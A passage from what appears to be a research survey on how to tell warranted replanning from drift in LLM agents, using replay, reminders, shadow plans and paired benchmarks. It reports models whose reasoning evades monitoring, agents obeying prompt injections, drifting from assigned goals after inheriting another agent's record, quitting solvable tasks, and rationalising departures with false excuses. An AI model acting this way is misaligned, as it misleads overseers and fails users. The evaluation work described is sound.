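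*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gives more direct evidence that written reasoning can drive an action. Its agents had to move files, some of which were locked. With its own reasoning, the small model Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 37 pairs of test cases and the locked one in 4. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning written for the other version of each case, the model moved the locked file in 39 pairs and the unlocked one in 4.

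Reasoning can drive an action without mentioning what shaped the reasoning. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions on which a hint had misled a model and, for each, chose a piece of reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, along with longer and longer portions of that reasoning. The model gave the hinted answer more often as the portions grew. The hint had evidently biased many small choices in the reasoning, such as whether to stop and reconsider. A reader would see a series of plausible steps, each with some influence on the answer, and no mention of the hint.

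*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research suggesting that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent that reorganises a complicated data migration probably has to work out the new order in writing. An agent can skip a test without working anything out, so its stated reason for doing so deserves less trust.

Developers' reports on newer models give no reason to relax this caution. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so it doesn't measure how well Astra explains an ordinary change of plan. But OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading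 the chain of thought. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model often says it cannot introspect reliably.

### Replaying the departure

An agent's stated reason for leaving its plan is best treated as a hypothesis, which an evaluator can test by changing what the agent sees. The evaluator restores the situation at the moment the trigger arrived (the event or finding that is supposed to justify the change of plan) and reruns the agent from there many times. Half the reruns include the trigger, and the other half replace it with an uneventful result. If the trigger caused the departure, the agent should leave its plan much more often when the trigger is present.

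*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides open-source software that can replace a tool's result at any step, after which the agent makes every later decision afresh. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to web research by deleting one of ten search results and replaying the search from that step.

The following numbers are invented. Two agents have reached step two of the repair plan, which is to write a failing test, and each has just opened an existing test. In one version of the task the existing test exposes the fault, and in the other it checks something unrelated. The evaluator runs each agent 20 times on each version and counts the runs in which the agent uses the existing test instead of writing a new one.

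| | Left the plan with the trigger | Left the plan without it | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 70 points | 40 to 84 |
| Agent 2 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 5 points | −24 to 33 |

Agent 1 is responding to what the test covers. If these counts are typical of the agent, at least 14 out of 17 departures would not have happened without the trigger, even if every run that leaves the plan without the trigger would also have left with it.

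Agent 2 uses the existing test almost as often when the test is useless as when it is useful. Its nine substitutions with the useful test look exactly like run A, and an evaluator who checked the test would approve of them. But the agent would probably have done the same without a good test, which suggests drift. The interval is wide, so the trigger may still have some effect. Narrowing the interval to about 10 points on either side would take nearly 200 runs of each version.

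One rerun of each version would be almost useless. At these rates, Agent 2 would leave its plan with the trigger and keep to it without the trigger in 0.45 × 0.60 = 27% of rerun pairs, and each of those pairs would seem to show that the trigger caused the departure. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which uses such pairs to train coding agents, warns that a single pair doesn't establish what an action contributed.

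Comparing the reruns with the original run is also misleading. Suppose Agent 2 leaves its plan, and an evaluator reruns it 20 times without the trigger and finds that it leaves in only 8. The trigger would appear to raise the rate of leaving from 40% to 100%, but rerunning the agent with the trigger gives a rate of only 45%. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, proves that in a simple four-step model, a comparison with the original run always gives an irrelevant step the same score as the decisive one. The protocol in *ReplayRCA* (2026) avoids this by adding a placebo whenever an agent is rerun with a changed action, which is a rerun from the same step with the original action.

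The uneventful result has to be one the agent could plausibly have received, since an empty file or a strange error message would itself be an event the agent might react to. Macar and colleagues found that sentences they had written and inserted into a model's reasoning had much less effect on its choices than sentences with the intended meaning that the model had generated in that context. Unnatural tool results might distort a replay similarly.

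The reruns should also begin right after the trigger and discard everything the agent wrote later. Otherwise the agent's reasoning could carry the trigger's influence into the runs that are supposed to lack it, as happened with the hints.

When an agent leaves its plan silently, the evaluator may not know which event to replace. Shah's software can search for candidates by resampling the agent's decision at each step in turn. Changing an early step gives every later step another chance to go differently, so early steps can look important even when they weren't. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a new decision still changes the outcome. The departure became settled at that step, but its cause may have come earlier. In 60 trials on Mahale's four-step model, Shah's rule always picked the step that carried out the decision, while in 52 of them Mahale's measure picked the earlier step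 that had supplied the information.

If a replay finds no effect, the trigger may still have mattered. It could push the agent off its plan in some runs and keep it on the plan in others. In Mahale's model, the decisive step has a measured effect of exactly zero in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancel. A strong habit can also hide a response to the trigger. If an agent leaves its plan in all 20 runs of both versions, the replay can't show whether it would have responded to the trigger without the habit.

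Replay also requires an environment that the evaluator can rewind. ReplayRCA re-executes every recorded action and checks that each result matches the original byte for byte. This is feasible for a code repository, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as emailing a customer. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and do not cover real side effects.

Even a clear result shows only that the trigger caused the agent to leave its plan, not that the trigger justified leaving. An agent that obeys a prompt injection might well leave its plan in 17 of 20 runs with the planted text and 3 of 20 without it. A slow test suite could produce the same numbers, even in an agent whose plan was meant to be followed despite slow tests.

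Evaluators can learn more by varying the trigger than by only removing it. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own statements, describes a test that changes whatever the model's reasoning called decisive and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. If the agent says it chose the existing test because that test covers the fault, the evaluator can change what the test covers and keep everything else the same, including its name and the fact that it fails. An agent that still uses the test must be responding to something else, perhaps to any failing test. If it stops using the test, the stated reason probably did affect its choice. The evaluator still has to judge whether that reason was good enough to justify leaving the plan.

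### When the cause is the earlier record

If replacing the trigger makes no difference, the agent may be responding to its earlier record. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) studied changes of goal rather than plan, but their experiments show how an agent can change course without learning anything that justifies the change.

In their main experiment, the agent manages a simulated investment fund. Its instructions are to maximise profit and ignore emissions, while messages from stakeholders press it to favour the environment. The researchers score each step by how the agent has invested the budget:

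drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money serving the assigned goal − money serving the other goal) / total budget

The score is 0 when all the money serves the assigned goal and 1 when all of it serves the other goal. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, drifted from the assigned goal under pressure. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, stayed at zero for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

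The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten steps, using ten random seeds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure when they ran on their own, generally moved further from the assigned goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

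The assigned goal hadn't changed, and these models had already withstood the same kind of pressure. This time, they started from another agent's wrong decisions, which don't justify making more. Part of the measured drift arises because a model that takes over inherits the portfolio and has to sell old investments to reach zero drift. In a related experiment, models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones. GPT-5-mini also had trouble when its instructions didn't explicitly say that existing holdings counted. These problems don't explain why some models moved further from the goal after taking over.

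The effect was weaker in a second simulation, where the agent had to put insured hospital patients ahead of uninsured ones. Only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably after a similar handover. The stock-trading handover also relied on a single GPT-4o-mini run, and all the models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. The experiments are good evidence that a record can change an agent's behavior without giving it a reason to change, but not good evidence of how often this happens.

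An agent's own past actions can have the same effect. In another experiment, agents pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote their instructions to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. A coding agent that has skipped validation twice might skip it a third time because it is repeating that pattern. An evaluator could check this by replaying the third occasion with a history in which the agent had validated each earlier patch.

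### Reminding the agent of its plan

Evaluators use replay to look for what pulled the agent away from its plan. The plan may instead have stopped influencing the agent, and evaluators can test for this with a reminder. They copy the run at the point where the agent left the plan, restate the plan in the copy, and see whether the agent returns to it.

An agent that has lost track of its plan should return to it when reminded. One with a good reason for its revision still has that reason after the reminder, so it should keep the revision. In run A, the agent should reply that the existing test is enough. In run C, if the agent had only lost track of step two, it should now write a test. Repeating the plan every five steps helped the agents in Liu and colleagues' study solve more tasks, but it doesn't show why an agent left its plan in a particular case.

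This test is unreliable if the agent is over-obedient. In run A, it might write a redundant test just because the latest message mentions one. Menon and colleagues' results suggest this is a real risk. They told agents to maximise profit in the system prompt, then immediately added a user message telling them to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while the Gemini models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user's message. That message was a contrary instruction rather than a reminder, but a model that abandons its assigned goal so easily may also abandon a sound revision to its plan.

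The reminder should therefore state what the plan was without telling the agent to follow it. "The plan's second step was to write a failing test" puts less pressure on the agent than "Follow the plan." The reminder should also not appear to come from a user who approved the plan. If that user restates the plan after the agent has announced a change, the agent can reasonably take this as a refusal, and should then return to the plan whatever made it leave.

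The evaluator can measure over-obedience by giving the same reminder after revisions already known to be sound. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that an agent that has lost track of its plan returns to it 90% of the time after a reminder. If the agent also gives up 90% of its sound revisions when reminded, a return doesn't help the evaluator distinguish a lapse from a sound revision. If it gives up only 10%, a return is nine times as likely after a lapse as after a sound revision.

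Using replay and reminders together is more informative than using either alone, because agents that respond the same way to one test often respond differently to the other. The table shows the results to expect if neither test is confounded.

| Why the agent left its plan | Does it leave less often without the trigger? | Does it return after a reminder? |
|---|---|---|
| It lost track of the plan | No | Yes |
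| A learned routine took over | No | Perhaps not |
| It had a good reason | Yes | No |
| It had a good reason but is over-obedient | Yes | Yes |
| It rationalised | Yes | Perhaps not |

Rationalised departures are the hardest to catch. For example, an agent might fail to write a test and then claim that the fault is too simple to need one. If the evaluator replaces the failed attempts with a successful one, the agent no longer needs an excuse and keeps to its plan. If the evaluator reminds it of the plan instead, it may just repeat the excuse. An agent with a good reason to leave its plan would produce the same two results, so to tell them apart, someone has to check whether anything the agent found shows that the fault is simple.

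### Comparing the agent with a plan it never sees

A reminder requires a plan to restate, and some agents never write one. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) gets around this by having software work out a reference plan and hide it from the agent.

Arjmandi's agent plays games from ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark for AI agents. A language model proposes goals, hypotheses and actions, but ordinary code controls what enters the agent's records and builds a plan from them. At any step, the code can therefore work out the plan that the complete system would have committed to, even when Arjmandi has switched off part of it. The code doesn't show this "shadow plan" to the model or act on it. To make sure that the shadow plan couldn't influence the agent, Arjmandi checked that the model received identical text, byte for byte, with it on and off.

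The purpose was to separate two kinds of drift that need different remedies. In **binding drift**, the agent keeps its intention but loses track of what the intention applies to. For example, a coding agent might intend to patch a faulty function but edit another with a similar name. Arjmandi's remedy is to restate each goal next to its object at a fixed place in the prompt. In **commitment drift**, the intention is missing from later contexts, so the coding agent no longer intends to patch anything. The remedy is to store the plan outside the model and have code read it at each step.

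The scoring follows the same division. The agent makes a binding error if it takes the planned kind of action but acts on the wrong object. It abandons the plan if it neither takes the planned action nor acts on the planned target. With the complete system, both rates were 0.00. Removing the remedy for binding drift changed neither rate. Removing the stored commitment raised abandonment to 1.00 and left binding errors at 0.00. The runs without the stored commitment had up to 394 steps at which a shadow plan was available for comparison.

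This jump is less surprising than it looks. With the store in place, code consults the plan at each step, so close agreement is largely built in. Without the store, the agent has no plan to consult, so a score of 1.00 means that its actions didn't happen to match the hidden plan, not that it adopted a plan and lost track of it.

The evidence is also thin. The result comes from one game with three runs of each set-up, and only two of the three runs without the stored commitment produced an abandonment score. Code handled the aiming, so binding errors could hardly occur, and the experiment can't show how common they are in other agents. Errors in the measuring software can also make an agent appear to drift when it hasn't, as when an early bug credited 96 clicks in a single run to the wrong object.

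The agent completed no level in any of the project's 52 runs. Arjmandi argues that this doesn't affect the drift measurements, because they compare the agent's actions with an internal plan whether or not the agent wins. That is right for detecting departures. But to call a departure a mistake, an evaluator needs to know that the plan was worth following, and nothing in these runs shows that the shadow plans were, so an agent that ignored one might have been right.

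A shadow plan would be more useful if it came from a planner that reliably completes the task and reconsidered the plan whenever the agent learned something. If the agent and the shadow plan changed course at the same step, the new information probably called for a change. If only the agent changed course, the departure might be drift, but it might not be, because two competent planners can choose different routes from the same facts.

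## Tests in which the need to replan is known in advance

In most runs, nobody knows for certain whether the plan was still worth following. A test designer can build the answer into each task by writing two versions that are identical up to a chosen point. In one version, the agent then finds something that defeats its plan, so it should leave the plan. In the other, the plan stays sound, and leaving it is an error.

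In these tests, the designer makes many pairs before any agent runs, so the results measure how well an agent distinguishes plans that need changing from plans that don't. Replay uses similar pairs to explain a single departure after it has happened.

In the repair example, the designer could put the fault in an outside library in one version, as in run D, and in the project's own code in the other. The user's report and the four-step plan would be the same in both. Before using the pair, the designer should check that the plan fails in the first version but some other plan works there, and that the original plan works in the second.

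The version with the sound plan needs a surprise too. Otherwise, an agent that rewrites its plan at every surprise will get a perfect score. At the point where the agent in the faulty version learns that the library is faulty, the agent in the sound version could see a warning about the library that has nothing to do with the fault. A third version with no surprise would catch agents that leave their plans without any provocation. In every version, leaving the plan before the chosen point counts as a mistake, because the agent can't be responding to the discovery.

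### Hits and false alarms

Psychologists score tests like this with signal detection theory, for example when they study how well people can hear a faint tone in noise. The hit rate *H* is the share of undermined plans that the agent abandons, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of sound plans that it abandons. An undermined plan that the agent keeps is a missed revision. A false alarm is drift, because the sound version gives the agent no adequate reason to abandon the plan.

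The agent's sensitivity, written *d*′, combines the two rates:

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and z(0.2) ≈ −0.84. The formula comes from a simple model in which each task gives the agent some amount of evidence against its plan, and the agent leaves the plan when that evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average evidence in undermined tasks and in sound ones, measured in standard deviations. It is zero for an agent that leaves both kinds of plan equally often.

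| Agent | *H* | *F* | *d*′ | Keeps its plan (half undermined) | Keeps its plan (10% undermined) | Right choice (10% undermined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 50% | 74% | 80% |
| Indiscriminate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Never revises | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The discerning agent and the indiscriminate one both keep their plans in half of the tasks when half the plans are undermined, and they differ only in sensitivity. When 10% are undermined, the discerning agent keeps its plan in 74% of tasks and scores lower on plain adherence than an agent that never revises.

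Sensitivity says nothing about how much evidence an agent demands before it leaves a plan. That is its readiness to revise:

readiness = (z(*H*) + z(*F*)) / 2

Suppose one agent abandons 95% of undermined plans and 50% of sound ones, while another abandons 50% and 5% respectively. Both have a sensitivity of about 1.64, but the first has a readiness of 0.82 and the second has a readiness of −0.82. Training the first agent to stick to its plans more could make it behave like the second without improving its judgement.

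Estimating these figures reliably takes a fair number of tasks. With 50 of each kind, the 95% interval around a sensitivity of 1.68 runs from about 1.1 to 2.2. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 also need correcting, because they make z infinite. The usual correction adds half an event to each count and one task to each total, but it can mislead when the two groups differ in size. With 10 undermined tasks and 90 sound ones, an agent that never revises would get corrected rates of 0.5/11 and 0.5/91, and so a sensitivity of about 0.85, even though it treats both kinds of task the same. Using equal numbers of both kinds avoids this, and the evaluator can still calculate how the agent would do if fewer plans were undermined.

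### Choosing the right new plan

In a warranted revision, the agent abandons a plan that has been undermined and replaces it with a good one. An agent that learns the fault is in an outside library and then deletes the feature that uses the library has noticed the problem but made things worse.

If *g* is the share of an agent's hits in which it also chooses a good new plan, its rate of correct revisions is *H* × *g*. An agent with a hit rate of 80% and a *g* of 75% handles 60% of undermined tasks correctly. Counting only those as hits in the formula would reduce its sensitivity from 1.68 to about 1.09, even though it would be just as good at noticing that its plan had failed. Reporting *g* separately is better because an agent that often misses failed plans needs different training from one that notices them but chooses bad replacements.

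The designer should allow for several good new plans. In the library case, an agent might report the fault to the user, switch to a working version of the library or write a workaround. Which of these is acceptable depends on what the user has authorised. It also matters how soon the agent changes its plan, because an agent that carries on for 40 actions after learning that its plan can't work has wasted most of them, even if it eventually switches to a good plan.

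### How ready an agent should be

The right amount of readiness depends on how often plans go wrong and on what each kind of mistake costs. An agent should leave its plan when its evidence is at least β times as likely if the plan is undermined as if the plan is sound. With *p* the share of tasks in which the plan is undermined,

β = (1 − *p*) / *p* × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed revision)

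If 10% of plans are undermined and the two mistakes are equally bad, β is 9. The best agent with a sensitivity of 1.68 would then abandon 32% of undermined plans and 1.6% of sound ones. It would choose correctly in about 92% of tasks, compared with 90% for an agent that never revises and 80% for the discerning agent. If a missed revision were nine times as bad as a false alarm, β would be 1, and the discerning agent's rates of 80% and 20% would be the best available.

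A benchmark with equal numbers of undermined and sound plans is good for measuring sensitivity but risky as a training target. An agent trained to maximize accuracy on it would revise too readily in work where plans seldom fail, unless missed revisions did much more harm there than needless ones.

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, define a persistent goal as one that an agent gives up only when it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. They also let a goal depend on a further condition, so that the agent can drop the goal if it stops believing that condition holds. Test designers could use the same idea. If a plan includes its reason, as in "write a failing test, because the repository doesn't have one", the designer knows which belief to make false in the undermined version.

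In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) distinguish three commitment strategies for keeping or dropping intentions. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has fulfilled it. A single-minded agent also drops an intention it believes it can't fulfil. An open-minded agent keeps an intention only as long as it still has the corresponding goal.

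A blindly committed agent would have a hit rate near zero. A single-minded agent would abandon plans that can't work but would miss cases where its plan could still work and another method is far better. Open-minded commitment suits an agent that chooses its own goals. An agent working for a user may drop steps that no longer serve the user's goal, but it has no authority to drop the goal itself.

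Kinny and Georgeff (1991) compared agents with different levels of commitment to their plans in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette's simulated grid, where holes appear and later vanish and the agent scores by reaching them in time. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time rethinking plans that still worked. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, though longer planning times favoured bold agents. Bold agents also benefited from reconsidering when particular events occurred, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

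### How often language models should replan

A rough calculation shows how the speed of the world and the cost of planning combine. Suppose an agent checks its plan every *n* steps, each check costs as much as *k* actions, and the plan breaks at a rate of λ per step. After a break, the agent wastes about *n*/2 steps before it notices. The total cost per step is then

*k*/*n* + λ*n*/2

which is lowest when *n* = √(2*k*/λ). If a check costs two actions and plans break once every 100 steps, the agent should check about every 20 steps. If plans break four times as often, it should check every 10. If checks cost four times as much, it should check every 40. False alarms add to the cost of checking. An agent that wrongly changes its plan at 5% of checks, and loses 20 actions each time, pays one extra action per check on average and should check about every 24 steps.

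Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, use a similar comparison. An agent should replan when the expected gain from a new plan exceeds the cost of planning, much as Bratman weighs the gain from a change against the downside of reconsidering. They divide the cost into three parts:

*C*(plan) = *C*(tokens) + *C*(latency) + *C*(noise)

The tokens are the text the agent has to write, and latency is the time this takes. Noise is the harm done by erratic changes of course. In their model, noise grows as the agent replans more often and shrinks as the average quality of its plans improves.

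To test this, they had Llama-3.3-70B plan at fixed intervals in two simulated environments: Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and a search through a network in which the agent saw only its surroundings. They ran each setting 100 times. In both environments, agents did best when they planned at intermediate intervals and worse when they planned at every step or never. In the network search, the agent that planned at every step also retraced its path most often. They found the same general pattern with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in a text adventure game.

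The lower score with frequent planning suggests that replanning made the agents' choices worse and didn't just use more tokens and time, although the researchers acknowledge that longer contexts may have contributed. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated from this experiment, because an agent that plans again may write the same plan, and nobody recorded which plans needed changing.

When told to plan only when necessary, models tended to plan always or never. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 1,024 games in which a larger model had planned at varying intervals. Further training rewarded progress in the game and penalised the tokens used for plans. The resulting agent scored 0.387 on Crafter, compared with 0.379 for the 70B model without this training, and generated 85% fewer tokens.

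According to an LLM judge, this second stage of training raised the rate at which the agent completed its plans from 16% to 20%, and the rate at which it appropriately discarded them from 35% to 41%. If these are shares of all plans, as they appear to be, the second rate could have risen because the agent got better at noticing failed plans or because it wrote more of them. To find out which, the judge would have to count the plans that deserved discarding and the sound ones that the agent discarded.

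*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) bases the timing of checks on what has just happened to the agent rather than on fixed intervals. Software triggers a check when the agent takes up a new subgoal, an action fails or the environment changes materially. Each check tests whether the subgoal still serves the user's task and is feasible now. If the subgoal is useful but blocked, the agent adds the missing prerequisite. If it no longer serves the task, the agent returns to the larger goal above it and plans again from there. After repeated failures, a separate diagnosis determines whether the agent should retry, add a prerequisite or return to the larger goal.

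This approach achieved higher success rates than ReAct, a standard method in which the model reasons before each action. The gain was up to 22 percentage points on AppWorld, where agents carry out tasks by writing code, up to 14 in simulated science experiments, and up to 10 in household tasks. Removing either the checks or the diagnosis reduced success, in several settings to below ReAct's level. A system that reacts to a problem without identifying its cause can therefore do worse than one with no special mechanism for replanning. These success rates don't show how often the checks led an agent to change a sound plan.

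Another way to reduce the tokens used in replanning is to limit how much of the plan the agent can rewrite. *Beyond Entangled Planning* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) divides a task into subtasks with explicit dependencies. When something goes wrong, the agent rewrites only the plan for the current subtask, and a separate component revises the overall structure between batches of subtasks. The method used up to 82% fewer tokens than earlier planning methods, but its performance was mixed. On simulated science experiments, for instance, it scored slightly below ReAct with one model and slightly above it with another.

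Limiting changes to one subtask helps prevent revisions larger than the evidence supports, but it could also delay some that are needed. In run D, where one discovery undermines three steps, an agent that could rewrite only the patch would keep working on the wrong code until the next review of the whole structure.

### Benchmarks with broken tools

Several recent benchmarks disrupt agents on purpose. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on 327 retail tasks with 1,665 tools. The agent starts without knowing most of the tools and has to search for them as it works. Every task needs at least five different tool calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns. The researchers used software to list the sequences of calls that solve each task.

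In the default mode, all of those routes are available, alongside tools labeled as unreliable in their descriptions. In the blocked mode, software replaces some of the tools that working routes depend on, but always leaves at least one working route. For example, it might replace a tool for looking up refunds with one that returns an error message, reports a refund status of "tuna", or looks up orders instead.

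GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of tasks in the default mode, about 30% when blocking left a single route, and 11.4% when the remaining route was the longest one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best default result, at 77.1%. Stronger models have appeared since, so the rates matter less than how the scores change under different kinds of disruption.

The most informative comparison kept the blocked tools the same and changed only how their replacements behaved. Models did worst when the replacements silently returned wrong values. Agents passed such a value on to a later tool call 42.2% of the time, but never passed on an error message. The disruption was equally serious in both cases, so much of the difference must come from how easily agents noticed it. In signal detection terms, silent failures give agents weaker evidence and reduce their hit rate.

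Agents seldom found another route even when a message revealed that something was wrong. In a further experiment, the researchers told agents to keep exploring whenever they were about to stop with a wrong answer, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five points. The message didn't say which step had failed, so some agents may have continued to trust the same bad value.

*PlanBench-XL* is closer than most benchmarks to the paired design because its default mode provides an undisturbed version of each task. But the researchers score correct answers and tool use, not whether agents abandon sound plans. Agents also don't have to state a plan, so they may have no definite plan to abandon. The replaced tools are broken from the start, so the agent discovers an existing obstacle rather than reacting to a change in the world.

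The two modes also differ in difficulty. Blocking removes easy routes as well as creating the need to recover, and agents did worse on tasks with longer solutions even in the default mode. Part of GPT-5.4's drop to 11.4% may therefore come from the length of the remaining route. A better control would remove the same tools without putting anything misleading in their place, so that the agent faces the same route with no false lead to abandon.

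Liu, Lin and colleagues compare their benchmark with 16 earlier ones and mark six of those as having unreliable tools, at least in part. The six include ToolGym, AgentNoiseBench and OpaqueToolsBench. The comparison covers seven features, such as whether tasks are long and whether agents must search for tools, but it doesn't cover whether a benchmark includes matched versions of tasks with working tools or measures false alarms. Robustness benchmarks usually measure how much performance falls when tools break. An agent that changed its plan at every opportunity could do well on such a test, as long as the changes didn't use up too many turns.

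### Drift from known solutions

The same study classifies a failed run as "irrecoverable drift" if it made some progress, then included a tool call that made none, and never made progress again. A call counts as progress if it produces a new piece of information that at least one working route needs. In the default mode, 72.4% of GPT-5.4's classified failures and 71.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's were irrecoverable drift.

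Drift in this sense means any departure from the known solutions, whatever the agent's reasons. Calling a tool whose description looks relevant may be sensible even if the result is useless. In the blocked mode, an agent often learns that it needs another route by calling a replacement and getting an error. Continuing to search down a dead end may even be a missed revision.

Other figures give better evidence of poor choices. For 78.0% of the useless calls in failed default runs, the agent had already found at least one tool that would have made progress. Agents also tended to use the tool they had found most recently, even when they had found a more useful one earlier, which suggests habit rather than judgement about which tool fits the task. However, the agent had only the tools' descriptions to go by, whereas the software could identify which tools were useful.

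The researchers conclude that agents rarely recover, partly because the agent made progress after a useless call in only 3.0% of the failures. But that figure leaves out every run in which the agent recovered and solved the task. Suppose 100 runs go off course. The agent recovers and succeeds in 60, makes more progress but still fails in 3, and makes no more progress in 37. It has then recovered in 63 of the 100 runs, but in only 3 of the 40 failures. To measure recovery, the researchers would have to count useless calls in successful runs too.

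Excluding interface-handling failures, GPT-5.4 gave up by declaring that it couldn't find the answer in 77.3% of failed default runs and 80.6% of failed blocked runs. The prompt had said that every task was solvable, so giving up is better evidence of an unwarranted choice than the failures classed as drift.

### Replanning on live websites

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) examined whether replanning repairs a poor initial plan. The agent attempted 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the home store. It first wrote a plan as a list of subgoals, either in ordinary language or in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. An LLM judge checked each subgoal. If the agent repeatedly failed to complete one, the agent could revise its plan once and either continue from its last success or start afresh.

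The researchers compared the plans with ones based on experts' notes on the essential stages of each task. They report that after replanning, the overall success rate improved substantially, but the plans became less like the human ones.

| Share of human steps | Ordinary language, before | After | PDDL, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched exactly | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Missing from the agent's plan | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |

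The revised plans were easier to carry out, and the agents completed more of their subgoals. An evaluator who scored agents by their similarity to a human plan would still have concluded that replanning did harm, because the human plan described one route in advance and the agent wrote its second plan after trying the site.

The initial plans may not have been wrong. When gpt-5-nano, the main model in the study, received the human plans, it completed only 38.5% of them. It often repeated failed actions or followed links that didn't exist. Because this agent frequently failed at subgoals that a person had chosen well, a failed subgoal is weak evidence against a plan. Replanning may have helped by giving the agent another attempt or a more detailed list of instructions.

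A second attempt with the original plan and the same number of actions would distinguish between these explanations. The human plans could also supply the missing condition, in which the plan is sound. If agents began with human plans recently carried out on the same sites, rewriting one after a misplaced click would usually be a false alarm. Evaluators would need to check the plans shortly before each test, because live websites change.

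### Flagging only hopeless actions

Known solutions take a lot of work to produce, and a good agent may find a solution the designer missed. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a metric that flags only actions that "no reasonable strategy would produce", without comparing the agent with any particular plan.

The agent moves around a grid, most of which it can't see at first. Some cells contain tasks that it can complete only after completing others, and the tasks have meaningless labels so that the agent can't guess their order. At every step, software works out which cells are worth heading for, usually the unseen cells and the locations of tasks the agent could complete now. Once the agent can complete the final task, that task's location becomes the only target.

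A step that enters an unseen cell or completes a task is never an error. Otherwise, a step is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any target. When there are several targets, an agent could wander between them forever while always getting closer to one, so the metric also keeps a "stale score" for each stretch without progress:

*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*

Here *c* counts closed loops in the agent's path, *e* counts crossings between the same two cells beyond the second, and *n* counts visits to the same cell beyond the second. A step that raises *S* is an error. An agent can therefore cross between two cells and return without error, but a third crossing is an error.

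Across 13 models, the rate of errors when the agent needed to explore strongly predicted success (*R*² = 0.947 on a logarithmic scale), while the rate of errors when it needed to use what it already knew predicted almost nothing (*R*² = 0.006). The researchers point out that the first result follows partly from the test's design, because an agent that doesn't explore can't find the tasks it has to complete. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but Claude tended to head straight for the final task while Gemini kept exploring along the way, and the metric allows both approaches.

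This leniency suits an evaluator who wants to avoid penalising warranted revisions, since an agent can change its plan any number of times provided that it doesn't go round in circles. But the metric will miss most drift. An agent that abandons a sound plan and moves into unseen cells gets no errors, because every new cell counts as progress. By the formula, this holds even when the agent knows where the final task is and could go and complete it. So while flagged actions are strong evidence that something has gone wrong, a low error rate is weak evidence that the agent had reasons for what it did.

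Stricter measures that don't use a reference plan have the opposite weakness, because they can penalise warranted replanning. *Arbor* (2026), a study of agents that optimise computer systems, measures decisiveness by checking each block of the agent's reasoning for a reversal of an earlier decision, such as abandoning one implementation midway to start another. An agent that replaced its first design after testing it and finding it too slow would lose marks, just as an indecisive agent would.

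The survey *AI Agent Systems* gives a simple measure of repetition:

loop rate = 1 − (number of different actions or states / total number of actions)

If a coding agent makes five different edits and runs the same test after each one, it takes ten actions of six different kinds, for a loop rate of 0.4. But each test run checks new code. Park and colleagues avoid this problem because their software has access to the whole map and can detect whether the agent's situation has changed. For a coding agent, the nearest equivalent would be to flag a repeated test only if nothing that could affect its result had changed since the last run. That would catch some aimless repetition, but it would flag nothing in the four runs of the repair example.
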